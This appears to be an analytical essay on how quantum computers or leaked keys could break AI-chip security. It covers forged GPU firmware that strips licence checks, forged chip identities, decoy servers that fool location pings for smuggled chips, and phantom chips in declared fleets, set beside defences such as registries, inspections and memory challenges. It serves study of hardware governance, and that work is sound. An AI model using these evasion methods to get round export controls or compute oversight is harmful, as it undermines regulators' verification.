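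Customers' data would also be at risk. In confidential computing, the driver and the GSP agree on a master secret and derive session keys from it. Gu and colleagues list 44 of these keys on an H100, covering commands, memory transfers and error reports. Forged code on the GSP would have the master secret, so a dishonest cloud operator could read what a customer sends, unless the customer's attestation check detected the altered firmware first.

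Forged firmware can change only what firmware decides. Some restrictions are in the circuits, and the difference can be subtle, as with fuses:

| Restriction | What enforces it | Effect of forged firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Licence check written in firmware | Code | The attacker can remove it |
| Speed limit that firmware sets | Code | The attacker can raise it, up to what the circuits can stand |
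| Fuse that firmware reads before enabling a feature | Code | The attacker can ignore the fuse |
| Fuse that directly disables a circuit | Hardware | None |
| Licence check built into the computing circuits | Hardware | None |

An attacker cannot add processing units that the manufacturer has cut off in silicon, or make the chip faster than its transistors allow. The ROM does not change, so the chip still checks the signature at every reset. The host supplies the FMC at every start, so the attacker has to provide the forged file each time. A genuine driver would restore NVIDIA's code.

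Only the SEC2 security processor can read the device identity key, so code on the GSP cannot copy it directly. This protection may be weaker than it looks, because SEC2 starts after the GSP, according to an NVIDIA engineer cited by Gu and colleagues. Public documents do not show whether forged code on the GSP could put its own code on SEC2.

### Version counters and external controllers

A rollback counter is a number in protected memory that can only go up and sets the lowest firmware version the chip will run. Petrie recommends one because an owner could otherwise reinstall a genuine release from before a restriction existed. The counter has to be kept current, because attackers can still use a flawed signed release on any chip whose counter has not been advanced past it.

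The anti-rollback counter does very little against forged signatures, because the attacker can sign firmware with a high enough version number. Its purpose is to stop attackers from reinstalling older firmware. Without it, an attacker could escape a new restriction by going back to last year's firmware, and would have no reason to spend weeks of quantum computing on forging a signature.

Some boards also have an external root of trust, a separate security controller that Gu and colleagues identify as Microchip's CEC1736. It checks the firmware stored on the card before the GPU starts, so forged FSP firmware would have to pass its check as well as the ROM's. If both checks rely on the same key, the second adds no protection against a quantum attacker. Separate keys of the same kind would double the attacker's computing time, and only a key of a different kind, such as a post-quantum one, would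 be a serious obstacle. Public documents do not show which of these arrangements NVIDIA chose.

The controller probably doesn't check the FMC, because the FMC arrives from the host's memory after the controller has finished, and in the public descriptions only the FSP checks it. An attacker with the FMC key could leave the firmware on the card untouched, and the controller would detect no change.

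### A licence check that forged firmware removes

In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes that AI chips should need a periodically renewed operating licence. A security module on the chip would block it from running unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require one, a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. If an owner obtained chips in breach of an export agreement, or refused a required check, the regulator would stop renewing the licence and the chips would stop working. CNAS suggests starting with firmware updates for exported chips and hardening the hardware later. It warns that today's commercial security features were not typically built to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

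Petrie works out the firmware version in detail and thinks that existing chips could support it within a year. Each licence is a small signed file that specifies one chip, a number of clock cycles and a licence number. His example allows 10^15 cycles, which is just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The firmware handles it as follows:

1. After secure boot, it looks in the chip's memory for an unused licence.
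2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, that its number is higher than any already used, that the allowance is reasonable and that the regulator signed it.
3. It records the licence as used and adds the cycles to a meter.
4. It counts the meter down as the chip works, and stops the chip at zero until a new licence arrives.

The firmware file contains the regulator's public key, and the manufacturer's signature protects it from alteration. An attacker with the firmware-signing key could sign a version that skips the second step or never counts down. They could also replace the regulator's public key with their own and issue themselves licences. None of these attacks requires learning the regulator's private key or forging one of its licences. Petrie acknowledges that an attacker who could load other firmware could "circumvent the entire mechanism", and relies on secure boot to prevent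 this.

To forge a licence, an attacker would need the regulator's private key, which is separate from the firmware-signing key and the chip's identity key. They could compute it with a quantum computer from the regulator's public key, which is in the firmware file. Each licence is valid for only one chip, so they would have to forge one for every chip. However, the chips would keep running the manufacturer's genuine firmware, so there would be no alteration to detect.

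Petrie suggests that several regulators might have to sign each licence, so that stealing one key isn't enough. A quantum attacker would then have to break several licence keys. But the requirement makes no difference to an attacker who forges firmware, who doesn't need a licence.

Moving the check into hardware changes this. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through the chip, each controlling an essential operation such as addition or data routing. When the power comes on, each block has an allowance of zero and generates a random number. It allows its operation only after receiving a licence signed for that number, and stops the operation when the allowance runs out. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5% of an H100's area.

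Forged firmware could not switch these blocks on, because the design treats everything outside a block as untrusted. At worst, it could stop the chip by failing to deliver the licences. The regulator's key would still be a target, because the main design uses elliptic-curve signatures. An attacker who broke the key could sign a licence for every random number the blocks produced.

Petrie lists this quantum attack among the threats and recommends mixing several kinds of block in one chip. Some would use post-quantum signatures. Others would share a secret AES-256 key with the regulator, so there would be no public key for Shor's algorithm to attack. A third kind would use no cryptography. Each of these blocks would hold 10,000 secret bits, and a licence would have to reveal 50 of them, chosen at random. After five years of monthly licences, about half the bits would be public, and an attacker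 would need around 2^25 guesses to fake the next licence, which would take about a year at one guess a second.

The last two designs put secrets on the chip, which an attacker with a laboratory could try to read out. Public-key blocks hold no secrets. Combining the two approaches would force an attacker to both break the public-key cryptography and extract the secrets, but nobody has built such chips yet. CNAS's security module could be either type of design. If it runs its own firmware, whoever can sign that firmware can remove the licence check, however well the module resists physical tampering.

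### What happened when signing keys leaked

No one has forged firmware with a quantum computer, but attackers and careless companies have exposed several firmware signing keys by ordinary means. An exposed key has the same effect on a device as a quantum forgery would, because a valid signature no longer shows that the manufacturer approved the firmware.

The closest parallel to an AI chip's start-up check is Intel Boot Guard, which checks the first firmware a PC runs. *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023), by the firmware security company Binarly, describes how it works. The PC maker programs a hash of its public key into fuses in the chipset. The matching private key signs a file that contains the hash of a second key, and the second key signs a description of the approved firmware. Someone with both private keys can sign modified firmware that passes every check.

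*Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) describes three leaks of Boot Guard private keys. In 2022, someone posted source code for Lenovo firmware on GitHub with five of the keys in it. In 2023, a ransomware gang published 1.5 terabytes of data stolen from the computer maker MSI, which included four more keys. In 2025, it emerged that Clevo, which builds laptops for other brands, had left two keys in a firmware update that anyone could download.

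The PKfail case, which Binarly disclosed in 2024, involved a different key, the Platform Key. This is the master key for UEFI Secure Boot, a later check on PCs that controls what software may start after the firmware. American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies firmware code to many manufacturers, included test Platform Keys with names such as "DO NOT TRUST" and expected its customers to replace them, but many did not. In early 2023, the private half of one of these keys appeared on GitHub in a file with a four-character password.

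| Case | Private keys exposed | Products affected | Can an update replace the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo firmware code, 2022 | 5 Boot Guard keys | 47, from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel | No |
| MSI, 2023 | 4 Boot Guard keys | 116 | No |
| Clevo, 2025 | 2 Boot Guard keys | 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices | No |
| PKfail, disclosed 2024 | 1 Platform Key, out of 22 test keys in use | 364 with the leaked key; almost 850 with any test key | Yes |

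The MSI count is more recent than the 166 products given in Binarly's 2023 article. Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) reports test keys in more than 10% of the firmware images in its collection, the oldest from 2012, but the known leak covers only the 364 products.

Binarly set up a free service that checks firmware images for test keys. Pagani (2024), in *PKfail Two Months Later*, reported test keys in 791 of the 10,095 images that people had uploaded, including firmware for medical devices, cash machines and voting machines. That is 7.8% of the images. Pagani gives 8.5%, which is the ratio of images with test keys to images without them. By October 2025 the total had reached 1,380 of 13,125, or 10.5%. People with a reason to worry were probably more likely to upload images, so these rates are a rough guide to the whole market.

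Devices with Boot Guard stayed exposed because the hash of the manufacturer's key is in fuses, and Matrosov and Pagani say it "cannot be changed". A manufacturer can't move an affected PC to a new key, so even its legitimate updates have to use the leaked one. Firmware with the leaked keys was still coming out in 2025, two or three years after the first leaks. Clevo withdrew the software that contained its keys, according to *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025), a notice from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws. The centre knew of no public remedy and could only advise users to watch for unauthorised changes to their firmware.

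A remedy for PKfail existed, but for years too few manufacturers looked for the problem, even though it had a public vulnerability number in 2016. In Binarly's data, the number of affected images fell from 2017 to 2020 and then rose again, perhaps because the industry had forgotten about it. Several companies contribute to each firmware image, and each relied on the others to replace the key. An automatic check introduced in 2019 searched for warning words such as "DO NOT TRUST" in the keys' names but missed keys in compressed files. As CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) explains, UEFI compares keys only with its own local list, and a warning in a key's name has no effect on the check.

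After the 2024 disclosure, vendors released firmware with proper keys, and Matrosov and Pagani found almost no affected firmware among 2025 releases. Vendors could replace the keys because the Platform Key is stored in rewritable memory. If NVIDIA's key hashes are in fuses, a broken firmware-signing key could not be replaced this way on its chips, as was the case with the Boot Guard machines.

In a more recent case, Google researchers found that AMD's processors checked updates to their microcode, the lowest-level code in the chip, using an example key printed in a US government standards document. With that key, the researchers could forge updates that the processors accepted. AMD had used the same key from its first Zen generation until at least the fourth. Its first notice covered only server processors, and a later one added the Ryzen desktop line.

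All these counts measure exposure rather than attacks. Binarly examined the firmware on MSI's website after the breach and found no malicious code. To use a leaked Boot Guard key, an attacker also needs write access to the victim's firmware memory, which protects most PC users from strangers. That requirement would not protect a regulator from the owner of an AI chip, who already has that access.

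Replacing a leaked key protects new products, because the thief doesn't have the new key. But a quantum attacker could compute the new key too, if it were another RSA or elliptic-curve key. The manufacturer also might not know that the original key needed replacing. Even the PKfail leak, which was on a public website for months, went almost unnoticed until Binarly reported it.

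## Forged identities, from posing as a real chip to inventing one

An attacker who forges a chip's identity gives the verifier a signature that passes every check but comes from something other than the named chip. It could come from an ordinary laptop, since signing a report takes only a private key and the verifier's challenge. Unlike a forged firmware signature, which gets a genuine chip to run the wrong code, a forged identity changes nothing on any chip.

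The attacker therefore runs no code on anyone's chip and gains no computing power. A laptop that presents ten thousand forged identities runs no faster. The harm comes when a verifier acts on a forged identity. A customer might send a model's decryption keys to a machine with no protection, or an inspector might approve a data centre with half its chips missing.

### What each broken key lets an attacker claim

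The attestation key authorises the least of the keys behind a report, because it should change with every update to the measured firmware. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results of its attestation checks, includes a test that the firmware identifier in the chip's certificate matches the report. An attacker with one attestation key can sign fresh reports for that chip in that firmware state, even while the chip is running something else or is unplugged. They would have to break the new key as well to report a newer firmware release.

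But updating the firmware doesn't cancel the old certificate. According to a draft specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, a firmware change "deactivates" a certificate because the chip no longer derives the matching key. The certificate works again if the chip returns to the old firmware. An attacker who has computed the old key doesn't need the chip to derive it, so the verifier has to revoke the old certificate or refuse reports from old firmware.

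The device identity key is much more useful to an attacker, because it certifies attestation keys. An attacker who breaks it can make an attestation key for any firmware state, including releases NVIDIA has not yet written, and sign any report the verifier would accept. The attacker can still impersonate only one chip, because NVIDIA's certificate ties the key to that chip.

An attacker who has a manufacturer certificate key can certify identities for chips that never existed. The Provisioner, Model and Root keys would all work, since each can be used to certify the keys below it. The attacker could also impersonate a real chip without breaking its key, by certifying a new key under that chip's identity number.

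| Broken key | What the attacker can claim | What the attacker cannot claim | Keys to break to forge 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation key | Any report for one chip in one firmware state | Another firmware state or another chip | 10,000, and again after each update that changes the measured firmware |
| Device identity key | Any report for one chip | To be another chip | 10,000 |
| Manufacturer certificate key | Any report for any number of phantom chips | To be a chip outside that key's part of the hierarchy | 1 |

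At about an hour per P-384 key, one fast quantum computer would need 14 months to break 10,000 device identity keys. A slow one that breaks four keys a year would need 2,500 years, but it could still break a manufacturer key in three months.

### A chip that moves while its key stays behind

The clearest use for impersonating a chip is to defeat a location check. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 were smuggled there in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, which Congress is considering as part of the annual defence bill, would require some way to verify where exported chips are. The options are inspections, company attestations (statements by a company, not signatures by a chip) and location pings, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible,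 Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026).

In a ping, a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond of the round trip. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite positioning would be a poor substitute because attackers can fake the signals and data-centre walls often block them.

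In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. Suppose it belongs in a data centre in Johor, and the landmark is in nearby Singapore:

1. The chip signs the landmark's challenge and the reply arrives within 1 millisecond, so the chip is at most 100 km away.
2. A smuggler ships the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore. Its replies would now take at least 26 milliseconds, and the check would fail.
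3. The smuggler has computed the chip's device identity key from the public half and left a copy on a small server in Johor.
4. The server signs the next challenge, and the reply again arrives within 1 millisecond.

The landmark's timing is accurate and the signature is valid, but the check has located the key instead of the chip. The chip in Shenzhen can work offline and never contact the landmark.

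This decoy problem exists without quantum computers. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an owner could try to extract the key from the silicon with an ion beam or a laser microscope. This is slow and can destroy the chip, and the owner has to repeat it for every chip. A quantum computer would make the laboratory work unnecessary.

At an hour per key, the smuggler would still need 51 years to impersonate 450,000 chips with one quantum computer. If the smuggler broke a manufacturer's certificate key instead, that one key would be enough to certify replacement keys for all the chips. The forgery would fail only if the verifier had recorded each chip's original key, or a hash of it.

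### Phantoms in a declared fleet

Phantom chips instead add false entries to the record. Today, a count of valid chip identities is a reliable minimum for the number of real chips. Some chips may not be counted, but every identity in the count belongs to a chip that NVIDIA made. Once an attacker has a manufacturer certificate key, the count is no longer a reliable minimum because it could include chips that don't exist.

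An operator might declare phantom chips for several reasons. If it has sold 1,000 chips illegally, 1,000 phantoms can fill the gap in its inventory. If a treaty requires each side to retire a fifth of its declared chips, a country that has declared phantoms can retire those and keep the real ones. A cloud company might want customers to believe it has more capacity than it does.

An attacker could also flood a registry with thousands of false identities. The registry's keeper would have to investigate each one, and an owner with something to hide could blame any odd entry on the forgeries. Someone with the device identity key of a competitor's chip could incriminate the competitor by making the chip appear to be in a country where it should not be.

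Phantoms cannot hide a chip that an inspector finds in a rack, and they cannot compute. A customer who rents one and runs a demanding job will notice that the chip is missing, unless the operator secretly runs the job on other hardware.

### A genuine chip that answers for another machine

Suppose a cloud provider rents out a cheap GPU as an H100. Whenever the customer asks for an attestation, the provider forwards the challenge to a real H100 and passes back the signed reply, so the customer gets a valid report from a GPU they aren't using.

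The chip named in the report did sign it, so no identity was forged. The attacker broke no key, so post-quantum signatures would not prevent this attack. The customer wrongly assumed that the chip that signed the report was also doing the work.

Attestation never proved a chip's location, its owner or the job it is running. The checks in NVIDIA's list cover the challenge, the certificates, the measurements, the chip's model and unique number, and whether debugging is off. The closest thing to a description of the chip's surroundings is an optional list of the connections between the GPU and its network switches.

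Confidential computing partly protects against relaying. If the verifier ties the report to the encrypted session between the driver and the GPU, the relaying machine cannot read the data. Intel (2026) treats attestation of the GPU alone as incomplete for this kind of protection. Its preferred method also collects separately signed evidence from the processor that runs the customer's virtual machine.

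A relay does not defeat the location check in the Johor example either. A server there could forward the challenge to the chip in Shenzhen, but the round trip would still take at least 26 milliseconds. A relay works only if the verifier accepts any genuine chip, because one H100 left in Johor could then answer challenges for a hundred that had been moved elsewhere. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes this weakness and proposes identifying the physical chip by its timing behaviour, which needs no key.

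### Registries, duplicates and revocation

A verifier can compare each identity with a list of the chips that exist. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, pairs timed pings with a registry of chips and their locations. A phantom chip with an invented serial number would fail the comparison, but one with a copied number would pass if the registry held only serial numbers.

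The list has to come from records that an attacker cannot rewrite with a broken key, such as factory output, shipping documents and deliveries. Large operators already keep some of these. In *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, a cloud operator's checks include whether a device followed the expected path through the supply chain and is in the expected data centre.

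The Open Compute Project suggests that an operator issue its own certificate for each device on delivery. The operator trusts the manufacturer's certificate at that moment and relies on its own afterwards. If the manufacturer's keys were broken later, phantoms created with them would lack the operator's certificate, so the operator would reject them. This protection would work only if the operator's own key were post-quantum. It also doesn't stop impersonation, because the operator's certificate still certifies a device key that a quantum computer can break.

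Checking for duplicate identities helps when the real chip and the forger both report. If answers under one identity come from two cities within a second, something is wrong, although the signatures do not show which answer is genuine. The smuggler in the example avoids detection by this check by preventing the moved chip from reporting. Verifiers would also have to share their records, since a cloud customer and an inspector might each see only one of the copies.

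A verifier can reject a certificate once its key is known to be broken. NVIDIA's revocation service reports a certificate as good, revoked or unknown, and NVIDIA can also place one on hold, which produces a warning. But a quantum attack gives no sign that a key has been broken, so nobody may know which certificates to revoke. The certificates also won't expire soon enough to help. In Intel's sample report for Blackwell chips, the device certificate chain expires on the last day of the year 9999, the date conventionally used for certificates that never expire.

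Revocation has three other weaknesses:

- A chip cannot replace a fused identity key, so a genuine chip would lose the ability to attest under that identity for good. Revoking a Provisioner certificate would do this to every chip below it. Trusted Computing Group warns that a single wrong attestation result can condemn hardware worth millions.
- The standard behind these services allows the answer "good" for any certificate that the authority has not revoked, including one it never issued. Phantoms would pass if NVIDIA's service works that way.
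- The answer itself carries a signature. An attacker who broke the key behind it, and could intercept the verifier's queries, could supply false answers.

The reference values are signed too. An attacker who broke the key that signs them could add the measurements of malicious firmware to the approved list without forging any chip's identity.

### Counting chips by hand

An inspector who physically counts the chips finds both missing chips and phantoms. The inspector doesn't need the chips' signatures if they can check the boards for tampering and compare the serial numbers with independent records. Ansari argues that AI hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, rather than impossible.

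Tavenner's article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, who assessed location methods with two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They judged five categories of methods on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They rejected mail-in inspections, video inspections and inventory software. Physical inspections passed, and pings were the only geolocation method that passed. Pings also cost less than inspections, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings in the more than 10 million cost scenarios the researchers simulated.

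That result favours pings only while the chips' keys are secure. If smugglers could compute device identity keys, a ping would no longer meet the security criterion, and the cheapest method would find only the chips of smugglers who had not left a decoy. Detection would then have to rely mainly on inspections, which CSET recommends as a supplement.

Inspections must also be unannounced. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version of the bill provides for "periodic" on-site audits but doesn't require them to be random. An owner with advance notice could borrow chips for the day of the audit. The objection is sound, and it matters more if inspectors can no longer tell from a signature which chips they are looking at.

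### Challenges that need a real accelerator

A verifier can also ask for work that a laptop could not finish in time. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested four such challenges in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, assuming that both the GPU and its host computer might be dishonest. They wanted to measure how busy a GPU is, but the same methods show whether there is a GPU at all.

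| Challenge | What the GPU has to do | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Try many inputs to a memory-hungry hash function until one gives a low enough result | T4, an older data-centre GPU |
| Delay function | Complete long chains of squarings, each step of which needs the one before | T4 |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply matrices with 32,768 rows and columns on the circuits that AI models use most | H100 |
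| Memory test | Hash random parts of a 60 GB dataset stored in the GPU's own memory | H100 |

The first three measure competition for the processor. Running language models on the same GPU delayed the answers, and larger models generally caused longer delays. The proof-of-work times varied widely by chance, so a verifier would need many samples. The delay function gave much more regular results.

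The memory test is the most useful against forged identities. The verifier loads a dataset that the GPU cannot compress, then sends a challenge at a random moment within a two-minute window. A chip that still has the dataset in its fast memory answers quickly, while one that has moved it to the host's memory must fetch it over a slower connection. In 550 measurements on an H100, response times in the two cases differed by more than 350 milliseconds, with no overlap. When a 72-billion-parameter model ran alongside the test, it pushed part of the dataset out of the GPU, and the test detected the resulting delay.

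The test added almost nothing to power use and barely slowed other work, but the dataset took up 60 GB of the H100's 80 GB. A verifier could hardly demand that much memory all day from a company that is using its chips. Short tests at unpredictable times, with some notice to load the data, would be more realistic.

Monfared and colleagues gave no false-positive or false-negative rates and set no formal thresholds. They also stress that their measurements are not cryptographic proof. They compared a GPU's own memory with its host's memory, and telling those apart is much easier than catching a forger who has prepared for the test.

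The approach still looks promising against phantom chips if the verifier challenges every declared chip at once, each with a different dataset. An H100 has room for only one 60 GB dataset, so 1,000 phantom H100s would need close to 1,000 real accelerators behind them. The B200 that Alpay and Alpay tested had 178 GiB, enough for at least two datasets, so one such chip might answer for more than one phantom unless the verifier set the time limit with that in mind.

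The test is weaker against impersonation. Monfared and colleagues add a fingerprint based on tiny rounding differences in a GPU's arithmetic, but it identifies the model, not the individual chip. Any H100 in Johor could therefore stand in for the one in Shenzhen. If the verifier tests all the chips together, the smuggler would have to leave one H100 behind for every one moved, which would eliminate most of the profit. Otherwise, one H100 could stand in for several.

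### Recognising one chip without a key

Manufacturing leaves small differences between chips of the same model, and software can measure them. In *DRAWNAPART* (2022), a study of how websites might track visitors, Laor and colleagues showed that variations in the speed of a GPU's processing units could distinguish nominally identical devices.

Tee and Happel apply the idea to location checks. Their program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip. The manufacturer or regulator would record each chip's results before sale. Later, a landmark would send a seed, a number that changes the race, and compare the chip's answer with the record. Using a new seed each time would prevent the owner from replaying an old answer.

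Tee and Happel tested 24 H200 chips with two seeds and ten runs for each. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better of two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%. That is a strong result for chips of one model, but a national fleet would have far more than 24 chips, and many more of them could have similar fingerprints. Tee and Happel have not yet tested whether the fingerprints survive transport, ageing and temperature changes, or whether an attacker could simulate them.

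Timing is a harder problem because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark has to subtract from the reply time to work out the distance. A chip that finished 1% faster than expected would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide 2,900 km. Overclocking alone might make a chip that much faster. Fingerprints of this kind could show which chip answered, but they would need a much shorter or steadier run to show where it was.

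Alpay and Alpay propose a fingerprint based on how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different regions of memory. The pattern hardly changed during six hours at full load. Their test separated two chips with 100% accuracy, but the chips were different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish that two chips of the same model would differ enough to be told apart. The pattern also stays the same from one test to the next, so by Tee and Happel's reasoning a host could record it and replay it in later tests.

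Their location results are more persuasive. With 168 measuring points around the world, they placed a rented B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. An earlier attempt with 30 points could not rule out Reykjavik for a machine said to be in Sofia. A dishonest host can slow its replies but cannot speed them up, so a fast reply is evidence that something is nearby, while a slow one proves very little. Identifying the device that replied depends on the fingerprint or the key.

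A verifier could record fingerprints for chips already in service while their signatures are still trustworthy. It would use the signature to identify each chip as it took the fingerprint, then rely on the fingerprint once the signature could no longer be trusted.

### Old reports as evidence

Attestation reports also serve as records. A company might keep several years of them to show that its chips ran approved firmware, or a regulator might keep them to prove a violation. Each stored report is convincing because only the chip could have signed it.

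That reasoning fails once someone can compute the chip's private keys, even for reports signed years earlier. An attacker with the device identity key could certify an attestation key for any past firmware state and produce a report with any date. A verifier's random challenge shows that a report is fresh only to that verifier, because an outsider reading the file later cannot tell whether the verifier chose the challenge in 2026 or the forger made it up afterward. The attacker could get the public keys from the archive, because the certificates have to accompany the reports.

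A guilty company could then fabricate a clean history. It could also dismiss a genuine report as a forgery, and nobody could prove otherwise from the signature.

Hashes can preserve the evidence, provided that somebody acts before the keys become breakable. The method works as follows:

1. The verifier hashes each report together with its certificates, the revocation answers and the reference values, since all of these depend on signatures.
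2. It hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single hash remains that depends on every report.
3. It publishes that hash somewhere that many independent people will copy, such as a newspaper or a public log.
4. Years later, it produces the report and the few neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the published one. For a million reports, that is 20 hashes, or 960 bytes with SHA-384.

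If the recomputed hash matches, the report existed on the publication date. If nobody could forge the signature on that date, the signature is genuine. Shor's algorithm does not help an attacker here, because it does not work on hashes.

The publication date must not depend on a breakable signature, because a timestamp signed with an elliptic-curve key would be as forgeable as the report. Software publishers already use logs that many parties can check, and the Trusted Computing Group recommends them to prevent retroactive tampering with published programs. The same kind of log could hold hashes of attestation reports.

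A timestamp doesn't prove that a report is true, because the log would also preserve a forgery if an attacker already had the key when the verifier published the hash. Nobody will announce the day P-384 becomes breakable, so each month of delay adds reports that might be dated after it.

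## What happens when one kind of key is broken and the other holds

An attacker who can forge firmware signatures cannot necessarily forge identities, and an attacker who can forge identities cannot necessarily sign firmware. That leaves four cases:

| Case | What the attacker can forge | When it could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Neither broken | Nothing | Today, as far as anyone knows |
| Firmware key only | Firmware for every chip of a type | Someone steals the firmware-signing key, or breaks it without being able to break the identity keys |
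| Identity keys only | Reports from real chips, and phantom chips too if the attacker has a manufacturer certificate key | On H100s, once a quantum computer can break P-384 but not RSA-3072 |
| Both | Firmware and reports | On Blackwell chips, probably as soon as a quantum computer can break P-384; on H100s, somewhat later |

If only one kind of key is broken, the other still gives some protection. Attestation can reveal forged firmware, and approved firmware can keep enforcing a rule on a chip whose reports nobody can trust. How much protection remains depends on the chip's design, and NVIDIA has not published some of the details.

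### Both kinds of key intact

Even with every key intact, a passing report covers only part of the machine. The GPU measures the firmware stored on the card, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads, according to an answer in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* The list doesn't include the driver itself, which runs on the host computer. The Greek security company CENSUS tested H100 attestation on Google's cloud and confirms this in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025). It recommends using the host processor's own attestation to check the driver.

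In one kind of workload report, which O'Gara and colleagues call compute accounting, a meter on the chip counts something like clock cycles, and a key unique to the chip signs the total. If the driver kept the count instead, the operator could change it without breaking any key, so the meter has to be in the chip's circuits or its measured firmware. No one has built such a meter to the standard a regulator would need, and Ansari names confidential computing on the H100 as the most relevant existing starting point. The rest of this section assumes that the meter exists in firmware.

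### How forged firmware changes the attestation key

Attestation can detect forged firmware because the chip's attestation key depends on the code it runs. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) is the standard description of this method, usually called DICE. A small engine in the chip runs first at every start. It hashes the next piece of code and combines the hash with a secret that only the engine can read:

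new secret = HMAC(device secret, hash of the next code)

HMAC hashes data together with a secret key, and nobody can work backwards from the result to the device secret. NVIDIA uses DICE in its ConnectX-8 network adapter and, according to NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates*, in its BlueField-3 data-centre processor. The process that Gu and colleagues describe for the H100 fits the same pattern.

Suppose an attacker has the key for the FMC, the first replaceable code on the GPU System Processor (GSP), but no identity key. On a chip that works this way, the following happens:

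1. The driver passes the forged FMC to the chip with a valid signature, and the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) accepts it.
2. Before the forged code runs, an earlier part of the chip hashes it. The code differs from NVIDIA's release, so the hash differs too.
3. The chip combines the hash with its fused secret and derives a different attestation key from the result.
4. The device identity key signs a certificate for the new attestation key. The certificate is genuine, and it contains the hash of the forged code.
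5. The chip signs its report with the new attestation key.

The verifier finds a valid certificate chain, a valid signature and the correct response to its challenge. Its entry for secure boot would probably be positive too, since the chip did check a signature and it passed. Only the comparison with the reference values fails, because the hash isn't on NVIDIA's list. A verifier that skipped this comparison would accept the chip.

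The forged code could report NVIDIA's approved hash instead of its own. But NVIDIA's verifier also compares the report with the firmware identifier in the chip's certificate, which comes from the forged code's real hash, so the false report fails. An accurate report also fails, because the forged code's hash doesn't match NVIDIA's reference values.

Some keys stay the same when a chip's firmware changes. Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a detailed version of the standard, adds a sealing key, which firmware uses to encrypt data that must survive restarts. The sealing key has to stay the same after an ordinary update, so the chip derives it from the identity of the firmware's signer rather than from the code. An attacker who has broken the signer's key can sign firmware as that signer, so the forged firmware could decrypt data that the approved firmware had sealed. If a meter stored its running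 total this way, the attacker could rewrite it. It isn't clear whether NVIDIA's GPUs have a sealing key.

### False alarms and well-timed restarts

A failed comparison does not prove forgery. NVIDIA repairs some H100-generation chips by permanently switching off a faulty memory channel, which changes the chip's measurements. In an advisory, NVIDIA lists five driver versions with which a repaired chip may fail attestation and advises customers to upgrade. An operator with forged firmware could therefore blame its failures on memory repairs. The verifier's best response is to require the newer driver, after which repaired chips should pass and chips with forged firmware should still fail.

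The operator can also run forged firmware for most of the month and restart the chip with NVIDIA's version before the report is due, because the host supplies the FMC at every start. The report will be accurate only for the moment when the chip signed it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) deals with this problem in the context of treaties, where a rule depends on certain firmware always being present. Its suggestions include a secure hardware counter that records when someone swaps the firmware, and attestation requests at random times with a deadline that has to be shorter than the time a restart takes. Electricity meters outside the chip could show that it was running when it was supposedly off.

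### Whether forged code can reach the measuring step

Measurement catches forged firmware only if the attacker does not control the component that takes the measurement, and if the device identity key signs certificates only for hashes that the genuine engine produced.

In a well-built chip, forged firmware can reach neither the device secret nor the engine's signing key. Google's profile requires the engine to measure the next code, derive its own signing key, block access to the device secret, sign the certificate and destroy its copy of the signing key, in that order, before it starts the new code. Forged code can therefore find only the secret derived from its own hash. The CHIPS Alliance (2025), an industry group, publishes an open design for a root of trust called Caliptra, to which NVIDIA has contributed. The design is meant to protect its most valuable secrets even from an attacker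 who controls all the replaceable code on the chip, including Caliptra's own firmware. A chip built to that standard would keep its device secret even if someone broke every firmware-signing key.

The DICE standard also allows a weaker arrangement, in which the manufacturer can update the engine. The engine does not measure its own code, so an update does not change the derived secret. The standard recommends this, because a new secret would force the manufacturer to certify the chip again. Customers are supposed to rely on the security of the update process, which will often depend on a signature. An attacker who can forge that signature can install an engine that records the approved hash for any firmware. The chip would then derive its usual attestation key and pass every check.

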